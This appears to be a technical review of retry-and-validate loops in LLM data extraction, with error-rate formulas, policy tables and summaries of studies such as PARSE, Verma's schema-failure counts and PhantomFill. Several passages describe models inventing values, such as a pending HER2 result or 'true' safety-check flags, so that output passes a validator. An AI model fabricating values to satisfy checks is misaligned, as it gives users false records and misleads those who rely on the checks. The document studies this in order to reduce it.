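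Fields that are easy to confuse should therefore go back to the model together. Fang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they combined the answers of several models by voting on each field separately. With the detailed schema, the combined record had an F1 of 81.5%, compared with 83.4% for the best single model. They attribute the lower score to mismatches between linked fields, such as a material and its composition. But with the conventional prompt, voting scored 75.2%, compared with 73.0% for the best single model, so mismatches can't always have outweighed the benefit of voting.

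Schema design can make it easier to keep linked values together. Fang and colleagues compared separate lists of widths, materials and doping levels with a single list in which each laser layer was one object. The single list raised average F1 by 1.8 points. It would also let a program retry one complete layer without changing the others.

Every field-level retry needs the source text as well as the confirmed values. Another Instructor example extracts a product's name and price, then makes a second call for its description, category and stock status. The second prompt contains only the name and price, so the model has to make up the rest. The example isn't a retry, but a field-level retry that left out the document would have the same flaw.

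### Keeping the best version

Another remedy is to save every attempt and return the best one instead of the latest. Ahmed and Galib propose this for AgentModernize but didn't test it. If each program in their results had received the better of its two average scores, the overall average would have been 39.1%, compared with 23.9% without feedback and 23.0% with it. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the evaluation tests to choose the better score, while a working system would have to rely on its own checks.

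In extraction, those checks can lead a program to select the wrong version. Under the original pathology schema, a program that only counted validation errors would rank a record with an invented HER2 result above the faithful one. It should instead rank a record with an unsupported value below one with an empty field, even if the schema requires that field.

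## When to retry and when to withhold a value

When a check flags a value, the program can send it back to the model or withhold it. The better choice depends on five rates, which a developer can estimate from a sample of labelled documents.

### One round of retries

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of extracted values that are wrong | 0.05 |
| s | Share of wrong values that the check flags | 0.8 |
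| f | Share of right values that the check flags (false alarms) | 0.1 |
| r | Chance that a retry fixes a flagged wrong value | 0.6 |
| b | Chance that a retry spoils a flagged right value | 0.2 |

The example rates are invented. As a share of all values, retries fix esr and spoil (1 − e)fb, so the error rate after one round is:

e − esr + (1 − e)fb

The loop helps only if esr exceeds (1 − e)fb.

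Out of 1,000 values, 50 start out wrong and 950 right. The check flags 40 of the wrong values and 95 of the right ones, so most of its flags are false alarms. Retrying the flagged values fixes 24 and spoils 19, which leaves 45 wrong and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.5%. If the program instead withholds all 135 flagged values, it delivers 865, of which 10 are wrong. That lowers the error rate to about 1.2%, with a yield of 86.5%.

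A program can also retry the flagged values, check the results and withhold any that fail again. After the retry, 100 of the 135 values are right and 35 are wrong. If the second check has the same error rates as the first, it passes 90 of the right values and 7 of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Right values delivered | Wrong values delivered | Error rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 950 | 50 | 5.0% | 100% |
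| Retry once, deliver everything | 955 | 45 | 4.5% | 100% |
| Withhold flagged values | 855 | 10 | 1.2% | 86.5% |
| Retry once, withhold what fails again | 945 | 17 | 1.8% | 96.2% |

The combined policy looks best for most purposes, but its yield depends on the second check sometimes accepting an unchanged value that the first check rejected. Ordinary code always returns the same result for the same value, so it would again reject the 76 correct values that the retry left unchanged, and the yield would be about 89%.

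How many correct values to give up depends on how much harm a wrong value does. Compared with retrying once and delivering everything, withholding loses 100 correct values and avoids 35 wrong ones. Withholding is better if a wrong value does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. This is surely true of a HER2 result but may not be true of a value in a product catalogue.

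The condition for the loop to help can also be written as a minimum error rate:

e > fb / (fb + sr)

With the example rates, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%. A round of retries would raise an extractor's error rate from 2% to 3%.

A developer can compare the records before and after one round instead of measuring the other four rates separately. The comparison gives sr, the share of wrong values that the round corrects, and fb, the share of right values that it makes wrong. In Zhang's test on yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its break-even point was therefore about 13%, above its initial error rate of 10.7%. Jacobson and colleagues tested a weak critic that flagged 46% of wrong values and 13% of right ones. With the values of r and b used here, a critic with those rates would have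 a break-even point of about 9%.

### Repeated rounds

Applying the formula again to the example gives error rates of 4.5%, 4.25% and 4.13% after one, two and three rounds. Each round halves the remaining distance to the break-even point of 4%, so the error rate never falls below it. If an extractor's error rate starts below 4%, each round raises it towards 4%.

This limit depends on strong assumptions. The program must recheck every value in every round, including those that have already passed. The rates must also stay the same from round to round, so that neither the result of a check nor the result of a retry depends on what happened to that value earlier.

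If the program freezes the values that pass, later attempts can't spoil the right ones, and the error rate settles at about 2.1% with every value delivered. But this calculation assumes that a right value the check has rejected has a 90% chance of passing next time. If the check is ordinary code, that chance is zero, so the loop continues until the model returns a different value that passes, and the program stores a wrong value. With no limit on attempts, all 95 false alarms could end this way. With the 10 wrong values that the check missed at the start, that would make at least 105 errors, more than twice as many as with no loop. The negative pen price in Instructor's guide is a false alarm of this sort.

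The chance that a retry succeeds probably falls with each attempt, because retries tend to fix the easy errors first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from mathematics. On average, Llama 3 8B solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

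### A field with no answer

The original pathology schema permits no right value for the pending HER2 result, so r is zero and every attempt is wrong.

Suppose the program searches the report for the extracted word and retries until it finds a match. Of the three permitted labels, only "positive" passes this check, because the report uses it for the oestrogen receptor. If the model returns "positive" in 5% of its attempts, a program that makes one attempt and withholds the value if the check fails has a 5% chance of storing a false result. With three attempts the chance is 14%, and with ten it is 40%. The extra attempts can't produce a correct value, so they only give the model more chances to return the one fabricated label that passes the check.

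Most fields fall between this case and the easy ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives a formula for the chance that an accepted answer is false:

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

Here α is the chance that an attempt is right, and ε is the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. The formula assumes that the check accepts every right answer. With ε at 0.2, about 1% of accepted values are false on a field that the model gets right 95% of the time. That share rises to 17% on a field it gets right half the time and 64% on one it gets right 10% of the time. If the model never gets the field right (α = 0), every accepted value is false, however small ε is. A single pass rate for the whole record hides these differences between fields.

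An escape value changes α itself. Suppose the source doesn't report a value and the schema allows "not reported", which the model chooses in half of its attempts, fabricating a value in the rest. If the check accepts 90% of the "not reported" answers and 20% of the fabrications, 82% of the accepted answers are right. Without the escape value, every accepted answer would be a fabrication, even with a check that catches 99% of fabrications.

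### Repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers

Researchers first studied this problem in programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why a cheap model often can't match an expensive one by writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They took programs that passed the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks and ran much larger sets of tests to find out which were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger sets. More attempts can't make an accepted program more likely to be correct, so a weak model with an unlimited budget may still do worse than a strong model with one attempt.

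Accepted answers can get worse with each attempt, because the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a program accepted on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 58% for one accepted on the second attempt and 42% for one accepted on the third.

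The researchers then gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even without counting the computation used. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the task at all.

Extraction can follow the same pattern. Suppose the 5% error rate in the earlier example comes from 50 fields that the model always gets wrong, and the model always gets the other 950 right. The program extracts each value again until one attempt passes the check, and withholds the value if none does. The table uses the same check as before, with a new verdict on each attempt.

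| Attempts allowed | Right values delivered | Wrong values delivered | Error rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 941 | 18 | 1.9% | 95.9% |
| 3 | 949 | 24 | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 950 | 45 | 4.5% | 99.5% |

The second attempt recovers about 86 right values and adds eight wrong ones, which many users would accept. The third adds about nine right values and six wrong ones, and nearly all the values added after that are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the error rate returns to 5% and the check has achieved nothing. Real fields aren't split so cleanly, but Hemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern with receipts. When Pixtral had 16 attempts at each receipt, yield rose and F1 fell.

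Lu and colleagues found a way to compare checks with little compute before building a loop. For a single problem, resampling without limit brings accuracy to the precision of the accepted answers. They measured this precision in one round and then ran real loops of up to ten attempts with 144 pairs of models. The pairs that looked best after one round also tended to gain most from the loop. However, the method ranks checks better than it predicts the final error rate. In the table above, precision falls from 98.8% after one attempt to 95.5% after ten.

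Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. If A is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, and P is the share of accepted attempts that are right, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is:

P × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that something passes. For the pending HER2 result, P is zero, so the product is also zero.

The same paper shows how a filter can look harmful under a different scoring rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, a programming agent fixed 32.5% of the faults in one attempt. Submitting only the attempts that a model-based verifier accepted lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. This score counts both withheld and wrong answers as failures, so it does not suit a database owner who would rather have an empty field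 than a false value.

### Checking the same value again

The program can ask for a second opinion on a value instead of requesting a new one. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, comparing one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts obtained the same way.

On 500 mathematics problems, a vote among eight judges changed final accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. It raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the judges were in favor, so the vote accepted them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

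More critic calls should therefore help when the critic makes occasional mistakes, but they may help little or even do harm when a document's wording misleads most readers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeated agreement doesn't establish that a learned judge is sound.

### Layers that filter instead of repairing

In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a benchmark of six reliability layers, the checks and corrections that engineers apply to a model's output. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks, which run as ordinary code, beat paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited the yield of the whole pipeline.

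This fits the model above if the retries fixed few values or spoiled about as many as they fixed. A filter can raise the accuracy of the remaining values, but it can't supply one that the extractor never found. InfoQ therefore recommends improving the extraction before adding more checks, tracking yield as well as accuracy, and replacing generation with deterministic lookups. The benchmark is a good reason to ask for the yield whenever someone reports that a loop improved accuracy, though one benchmark can't show that self-correction never repairs records.

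Tesseract Academy (2026), a private organisation, reports a gain of this kind from filtering answers with a simple source check. The check looks for an answer's source in the retrieved passage, not the whole document. It raised accuracy among the answers served by nine points without extra model calls. The check works mainly on numbers, and its flags are much less informative when the answer is a judgement.

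Sometimes neither retrying nor withholding makes sense. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs from an industrial site into structured summaries. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required particular sections for the next crew, the compliance dashboard and the audit trail. Withholding would have left nothing to deliver, and retrying was unlikely to help because a 100% failure rate suggests a fault in the design. The engineers instead moved part of the work from the model into ordinary code.

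### Calls and delay

Even when a check flags a small share of values, most records can need a retry. In the first example, the check flags 13.5% of values. If the flags are independent, a record with 20 fields has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The 1,000 values would fill 50 such records, and about 47 of them would need a retry. Those 47 calls would leave five fewer wrong values, so removing each error would take more than nine calls.

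If the critic is a language model that reads the whole record in one call, retrying takes even more compute and time. A record that passes at once takes two calls, and each retry adds two more, one to extract and one to check. A record that uses all of its three allowed retries therefore takes eight calls. The calls must run one after another, so at ten seconds each the wait grows from 20 seconds to 80. Retrying only the failed fields shortens the output, but the model still has to read the document again.

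Reducing false alarms lowers both the number of calls and the error rate. If the check flagged 1% of correct values instead of 10%, the share of 20-field records needing a retry would fall to about 64%, and the error rate after one round would be 2.8% instead of 4.5%.

Published failure rates often leave out repair calls. Fronset's *A Near-Zero LLM Failure Rate Can Still Hide a Heavy Repair Load*, a vendor's benchmark, separates outputs that failed outright from those that needed a repair call. MiniMax M2.5 failed outright in only 0.4% of 40,876 attempts, but 34.3% of its outputs needed repair. In one set of results, the newer MiniMax M3 failed outright more often (5.0%) but needed fewer repairs (18.1%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned usable output the first time in 98.1% of attempts. At one call per repair, M2.5 would need about 134 calls for every 100 tasks, so a low price per call could be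 misleading.

Generating independent answers in parallel saves time, but generating them one at a time and stopping at the first that passes uses fewer model calls. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget and solved about as many problems. Withholding a value after the first check needs no further model calls, although a person may have to supply the missing value.

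## What retries have been shown to repair

Retries are good at making records conform to a schema. There is much less evidence that they make the values correct, because many studies stop measuring once a record conforms.

### Verma's count of schema failures

Verma provides the most detailed count, from a test of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on questions about general knowledge and company finances. For each question, the model listed the people, places or organisations involved, then gathered facts about them, then wrote an answer. Each step had its own Pydantic schema. If the output failed validation, the program sent the error back to the model and retried the step, up to three times.

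The main analysis covers 3,997 attempts. Of the 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. Retries eventually produced a valid output for 679 of the 704 that failed, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Adding up Verma's figures for each model shows what was wrong with the first attempts:

| Problem with the first attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| Code-block markers around the JSON | 512 |
| Identifier in the wrong format | 93 |
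| Text over the length limit | 44 |
| A copy of the schema instead of a record | 37 |
| Ordinary text before the JSON | 9 |
| Label not on the permitted list | 8 |
| Empty reply | 1 |

Many of these failures didn't need a model to repair them. Removing the code-block markers with ordinary code would have made 294 of the 704 outputs valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also exceeded a length limit 18 times, usually by a small margin, and all 18 outputs passed when Verma checked them against a schema with higher limits.

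Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for most of the failures. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it put code-block markers around every record. After one error message, 240 of the second attempts were valid and 165 still had the markers. No later attempt had them, and 451 of the 475 outputs eventually passed. For the other eight models combined, retries repaired 228 of 229 failed outputs.

In all 24 outputs that Haiku failed to repair, a field was too long from the first attempt through the last. The validator couldn't parse a record with code-block markers around it, so the error message mentioned only the parsing problem. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model first received an error about the length limit just before its last attempt. Across the study, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) named only a parsing error when the record also broke the schema. Verma recommends removing the markers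 before validating, so that the message names the schema violation, but didn't test whether this leads to more repairs.

Every retry included the error message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another attempt. The message probably did help Haiku drop the markers, because the model ran at temperature 0 and repeating the same prompt would probably have produced the same markers. A short notice that the output was invalid might have worked as well.

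Verma measured only conformance, not whether the values were true. In the second step, the model had to give one to three facts about each entity. The prompt had no separate place for a source document, so some of the facts may have come from the model's memory. A repair can also make a faithful value less faithful. One model turned an address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but "building" would be there only to satisfy the rule. A model that shortens a text to meet a length limit may leave out or change a fact, and the result would still count as a successful repair in this study.

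### PARSE and its claim of 92% fewer errors

*PARSE*, from researchers at Amazon, measures whether the extracted values are correct. Its extraction component, SCOPE, is the loop described earlier, which checks required fields, grounding (whether each value appears in the source) and schema rules. Another component, ARCHITECT, rewrites the schema with clearer descriptions and stricter rules before extraction begins.

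The researchers tested three Claude models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on 240 retail conversations, 1,600 web pages, and a large public collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant. The baseline used constrained decoding and examples in the prompt, but had no checks. An extraction counted as correct only if all the required fields were right and properly formatted. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original schemas. The last column is calculated from the other two.

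| Data | Baseline accuracy | SCOPE accuracy | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail conversations | 75.0% | 88.6% | 54% |
| Task dialogues | 92.3% | 94.2% | 25% |
| Web pages | 24.5% | 89.2% | 86% |

The gain on web pages is very large, and the other four models had similar gains. Retries also raised the average extraction time per page from 9.1 to 25.6 seconds. With the rewritten schema, accuracy reached 93.1% and the time fell to 19.1 seconds.

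The researchers also claim that SCOPE reduces extraction errors by 92% within the first retry, compared with a baseline that "simply" prompts the model again after a failure. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the error message. But the researchers don't give the wording of the baseline's second prompt, state which models and datasets the 92% average covers, or make clear whether an "error" is a wrong value or a failed check.

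The accuracy results suggest that the 92% reduction refers to failed checks. The error rate did not fall by 92% in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, even when ARCHITECT and SCOPE were used together. The largest fall was about 91%, from 75.5% to 6.9%, and that was against a baseline with no retries. If the 92% does refer to failed checks, it shows only that a model is more likely to pass a check when the message explains what failed.

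The main results can't isolate the effect of the error message either, because SCOPE also uses a different prompt. The prompt tells the model to work through the fields one at a time, reason before answering and return null if unsure. The researchers didn't test this prompt without the checks, so some of the gain may have come from better instructions on the first attempt.

### What PARSE shows about fabrication

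The researchers say that the grounding check prevents hallucinations, but they don't count fabricated values separately. In their main web example, the baseline returned real text with too much detail rather than a fabricated value. It gave the whole page title, "2010 Subaru Legacy 2.5 i 4dr Sedan", when the correct model name was "2010 Subaru Legacy".

A grounding check would accept that answer because the whole string is on the page. The example's original schema requires only text, so none of SCOPE's three checks would reject the answer. The rewritten schema adds a pattern that rejects it, but only because the pattern doesn't allow the full stop in "2.5", so "2010 Subaru Legacy Sedan" would pass. Since SCOPE reached 89.2% on web pages with the original schemas, something other than this pattern must explain most of the gain.

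Two retail examples are closer to fabrication. In one, a user asked for a product's sales in Italy, and the assistant asked for a time period, suggesting "last week", "MTD" (month to date) or a specific date range. The baseline entered MTD, which the user hadn't chosen. In the other, a user was considering a new price of either $39.99 or $49.99, and the baseline entered $49.99. A text search wouldn't have caught either error because both values appear in the conversations. SCOPE returned no record in either case, possibly because of the instruction to return null if unsure. These are good outcomes, but SCOPE withheld the doubtful values instead of correcting them, and it also withheld the product codes the users had stated.

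SCOPE also recovered some omitted values. In one dialogue, a user changed a restaurant booking to McDonald's, and SCOPE filled in the restaurant's name where the baseline left it empty. The researchers credit the grounding check with catching confusion between old and new prices. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the check, since both prices would normally be in the source.

PARSE is reasonable evidence that better prompts, checks and retries can together improve extraction. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from returning errors to the model, or whether the combination reduced fabrication.

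### How to isolate the effect of the error message

A controlled experiment would start with one saved set of first extractions. Each record that failed a check would then go through three versions of the retry:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No feedback | The original prompt again |
| Bare error | The original prompt, the rejected record and a notice that it failed |
| Detailed error | The original prompt, the rejected record and an explanation of what failed |

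All three versions would use the same model, sampling settings, checks and maximum number of calls. People would then compare the final records with the documents. They would count fabricated values, misplaced values and omissions separately, because a single accuracy figure might not show that a message had led the model to fabricate a value it had previously omitted.

Any test of feedback needs a comparison with retries that have none, because many failures disappear on a second attempt anyway. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) measured this on real bugs in Python programs. A plain retry, with no information about the failed attempt, fixed 29.8% of 181 failures. Giving the model a written lesson from its failure raised this rate by about seven percentage points. Without the plain retry for comparison, all the repairs would have seemed due to the lesson,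 although most would probably have happened without it.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) offers a way to vary the detail of feedback, from "The answer is wrong!" to an analysis by a stronger model. But the models that wrote the detailed feedback could see the correct answers, which a working extraction system doesn't have. Ray and Goyal's comparison of bare and detailed error messages in text games didn't have this problem, but it had no version without feedback.

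The experiment should also count the correct values that retries spoil. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) similarly counts correct claims that a verifier rejected and the model then rewrote. The study takes a final round with no rejected claims to mean that the loop has finished, not that the answer is correct.

Fabrications may be rare. If an extractor fabricates 1% of its values, a test with 1,000 values will start with about ten fabrications, too few to show whether one message removes more of them than another. The test should therefore include many fields whose values are missing from the documents, such as the pending HER2 result.

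### Results from theorem proving and programming

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) ran this kind of experiment outside extraction, testing two models on difficult mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. They started with one failed proof for each problem and gave the model four independent attempts with each version of the prompt. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

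| What the prompt added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and error | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and error | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and another problem's error | 26 | 16 |

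Li and Li found that Qwen solved 45 problems when it started afresh, but only 18 when the prompt included its failed proof. Adding the error message to the failed proof raised the number to 40, so the error mostly made up for the harm done by showing the proof. The content of the error mattered, since an error from another problem raised the number only to 26. For DeepSeek-Prover, adding the error didn't help at all.

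The harm came partly from models copying their earlier mistakes. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 60.8% of attempts when the proof was in the prompt. When Li and Li showed it a failed proof of another theorem instead, the rate fell to 1.6% and solved problems rose from 14 to 33.

Qwen's improvement came mainly from 50 problems whose failed proofs used an obsolete version of Lean's syntax. Adding the error raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on these problems, but only from 10 to 15 on the other 117. This suggests that in extraction, returned errors may help more with formatting mistakes than with misread documents.

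Repeated repair did not do better than fresh attempts. Li and Li gave each model up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, with ten runs per problem. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when the prompt included failed proofs and errors, and in 62.8% with fresh attempts. For DeepSeek-Prover, the rates were 24.5% and 75.3%. Qwen's gap could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is too large for that. Repair attempts also averaged over 9,000 input tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for fresh attempts.

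İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a similar pattern with three very small programming models. The test used 290 combinations of model and task for which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each method then had four more attempts. Showing the failed code alone led to 8 solutions. Adding facts from running the code raised this to 26, while adding the same number of generic bullet points raised it only to 11. Fresh attempts without feedback also produced 26 solutions.

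These results may not carry over directly to extraction. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a model can retry without the risk that a wrong answer will pass, but a source check can accept a wrong answer. Copying is also less harmful in extraction, because most of a rejected record may be correct and the model should leave the correct fields unchanged.

Fresh attempts may also be less useful in extraction. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, found that many errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value each time. Agreement between repeated answers was therefore a weak sign of correctness. For these errors, an informative error message could work better than a fresh attempt, if the check detects the error and the document contains the answer.

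### What extraction studies have compared

No published extraction study seems to have run the full comparison, but several have tested parts of it.

In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model call could correct the first answers using the document and the extraction template, without an error message. Agreement with the reference rose from 73.3% to 80.5%, and from 61.1% to 76.6% on difficult cases. The researchers suggest that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one from scratch. They didn't report a second extraction that ignored the first answers, so some of the gain could have come from trying again.

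*Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction* (2025) found almost no gain from a similar step. GPT-4o extracted details from product descriptions and was then asked to correct any mistakes in its output. With the simplest prompt, this raised the score by 0.4 points on one dataset and 0.1 on the other. Both the extraction and correction prompts included the same definitions and examples. Otherwise, a correction step can look useful merely because its prompt explains the task better.

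A higher pass rate can also come with little improvement in quality. *RaV-IDP* (2026) extracted 500 tables and sent many of those that failed a quality check to a GPT model for another extraction. The share that passed rose from 61.2% to 76.0%, but the average quality score rose only from 0.539 to 0.541. *RaV-IDP* switched models instead of retrying with feedback, but evaluating a retry loop only by its pass rate could mislead in the same way.

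Many evaluations also leave out the errors that matter most, which are valid but wrong extractions. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), where models convert diagrams to JSON, the program retries only invalid output, so it never retries these errors. The researchers sensibly report the first extractions as their main result and the retries separately. Their retries also allow longer outputs, so an increase in valid JSON might not be due to the error message.

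### Other reasons a loop can look better than it is

Ordinary variation between runs can be about as large as the effect of a check. *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026), an audit of extraction from reports on cyberattacks, compared two runs of GPT-4o whose F1 scores differed by 0.0158, while validation raised that model's F1 by 0.0169. The two runs went through different providers, which may explain some of the difference. To avoid this problem, the researchers applied every version of their checks to the same saved extraction. A retry experiment can also reuse saved first attempts, but it has to repeat the retries several times because they require new model calls.

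Sampling settings can also distort comparisons between repairing an output and generating a new one. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repairing programs used fewer tokens than generating new ones. But the model always chose the most probable next token when repairing programs, and sampled more randomly when generating new ones. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the feedback with the effect of the sampling method.

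The number of attempts also affects the result. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that the first three or four repairs produced most of the gains in several programming tasks, and recommended that researchers vary the limit on attempts instead of fixing it arbitrarily. Two methods that make the same number of calls may still use different amounts of computation, because a repair prompt may contain every earlier attempt. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) showed that taking the most common of a model's several answers could compete with much more elaborate methods when both had the same computing budget.

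Results on one model or task may not hold for another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, Jerge and Evans (2025) tested six ways of improving a model's answers without retraining it, including step-by-step reasoning, voting and debate between several copies of a model. Every method lowered performance on at least one benchmark, according to their summary, *TMLR: Inference-time Methods for LLM Reliability*. Methods that helped weaker models often didn't help stronger ones.

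Retry loops may likewise help less as extractors improve, because a better extractor leaves fewer errors to fix. In Verma's study, Haiku 4.5 produced invalid output in 66.1% of its attempts, compared with between 3.5% and 5.3% for the three GPT-5.6 models. A loop that repairs only schema errors therefore has little to fix in the newer models' output, even if many of the records that pass validation contain wrong values.

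## How returned errors can produce fabricated and padded entries

If a schema requires something the document doesn't contain, no truthful reply can pass validation. Returning the error to the model then makes a false reply more likely.

### A required field with no answer

Suppose the model correctly leaves `her2_status` out of the record because the HER2 result is pending. The program in Verma's study would send a retry message that begins "Your JSON failed validation with these errors" and lists `her2_status` as a required property. Since the original schema also rejects null and "pending", the model can pass validation only by inventing a result.

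Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, used a validator with an even narrower rule. Three small open models read 320 invented patient descriptions and returned a record of the diagnosis and treatment for each. Two fields stated whether allergies and drug interactions had been checked, and the validator accepted only "true" for both. A model that answered "false" would receive an error naming the field and the rule, and could pass only by changing its answer to "true", whether or not anyone had checked.

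With up to three retries, the share of conforming records rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Shen didn't report whether any flag changed from false to true, or assess whether the records were clinically correct. Most errors were about notation, such as "BD" instead of "BID" for twice a day, so many repairs were probably harmless. But one record failed after all its retries because it gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, and the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and units. Failing was better than changing the unit to mg, which would have passed validation but turned an hourly dose per kilogram of body weight into a single fixed dose.

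### PhantomFill

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent an answer when the input doesn't contain one. The main test used 40 social-media posts that showed how many likes and replies each had received, but not what the replies said. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, and Usman varied only the format of the answer:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
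- **JSON with escape values:** a record in which the model could enter "insufficient_evidence" for a fixed label and null for text or a list.
- **JSON with required fields:** a record that required a sentiment label, a list of themes with a minimum length and a representative quotation, with no escape value.

Any concrete answer was a fabrication, so ordinary code could score the JSON records. A language model scored the prose answers, and a second model gave the same score in 93% of cases. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication.

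| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

The result was clearest for GPT-5.5, which fabricated an answer in all 40 trials with required fields. When it answered in prose, it almost always pointed out that there were no replies to describe, and it used the escape values whenever they were available.

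Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, but the format could have made little difference for most of the other models. Eight of the nine open models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, and Sonnet 4.6 fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose. Their main problem was describing reactions they had no evidence for, whatever the format.

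Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored low in the last column mostly because they broke the schema. Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials, explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. An ordinary validator would treat these replies as malformed output and send them back. Usman tested no retries, so we don't know whether the models would still refuse after an error message. In Verma's study, Haiku eventually stopped adding the code-block markers that its validator rejected, but changing its formatting is a much smaller step than inventing an answer.

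#### Labels are riskier than free text

Usman's second test used 20 customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in prose or with escape values, and fabricated in every record with required fields. But the fabrications were concentrated in one field:

| Required field | Records with a fabrication, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (fixed label) | 20 |
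| Main complaints (list) | 3 |
| Representative quotation (free text) | 0 |

GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available, which is a valid value for a text field. The sentiment field had no equivalent option, so the model inferred that the customer was "frustrated" from details such as the ticket's priority. The HER2 field has the same weakness because it accepts only fixed labels.

Free text is safer only if the other checks allow the disclaimer. If the model wrote "no quote available", a source check that searched the ticket for those words would find nothing and return an error. That error would encourage the model to replace an honest statement with a quotation.

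The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any format, even though one of them, Sonnet 4.6, had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. A model's behaviour on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals didn't come from a general reluctance to complete the form.

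### Why an escape value may go unused

An escape value helps only if the model uses it. Usman tested whether open models would use one when constrained decoding prevented them from refusing in prose. Five models ran 40 trials each, with "insufficient_evidence" or null available in every field. None used an escape value for the sentiment, themes or quotation, the fields that counted towards the fabrication score. Two models used one a total of 12 times in a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

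Instructions in the prompt can also fail to prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, went from fabricating every time to returning records full of nulls. Each model had only ten trials, but these differences are too large to be chance. A retry loop could undo Phi-4's improvement, because nulls violate the schema and the validator would reject every such record.

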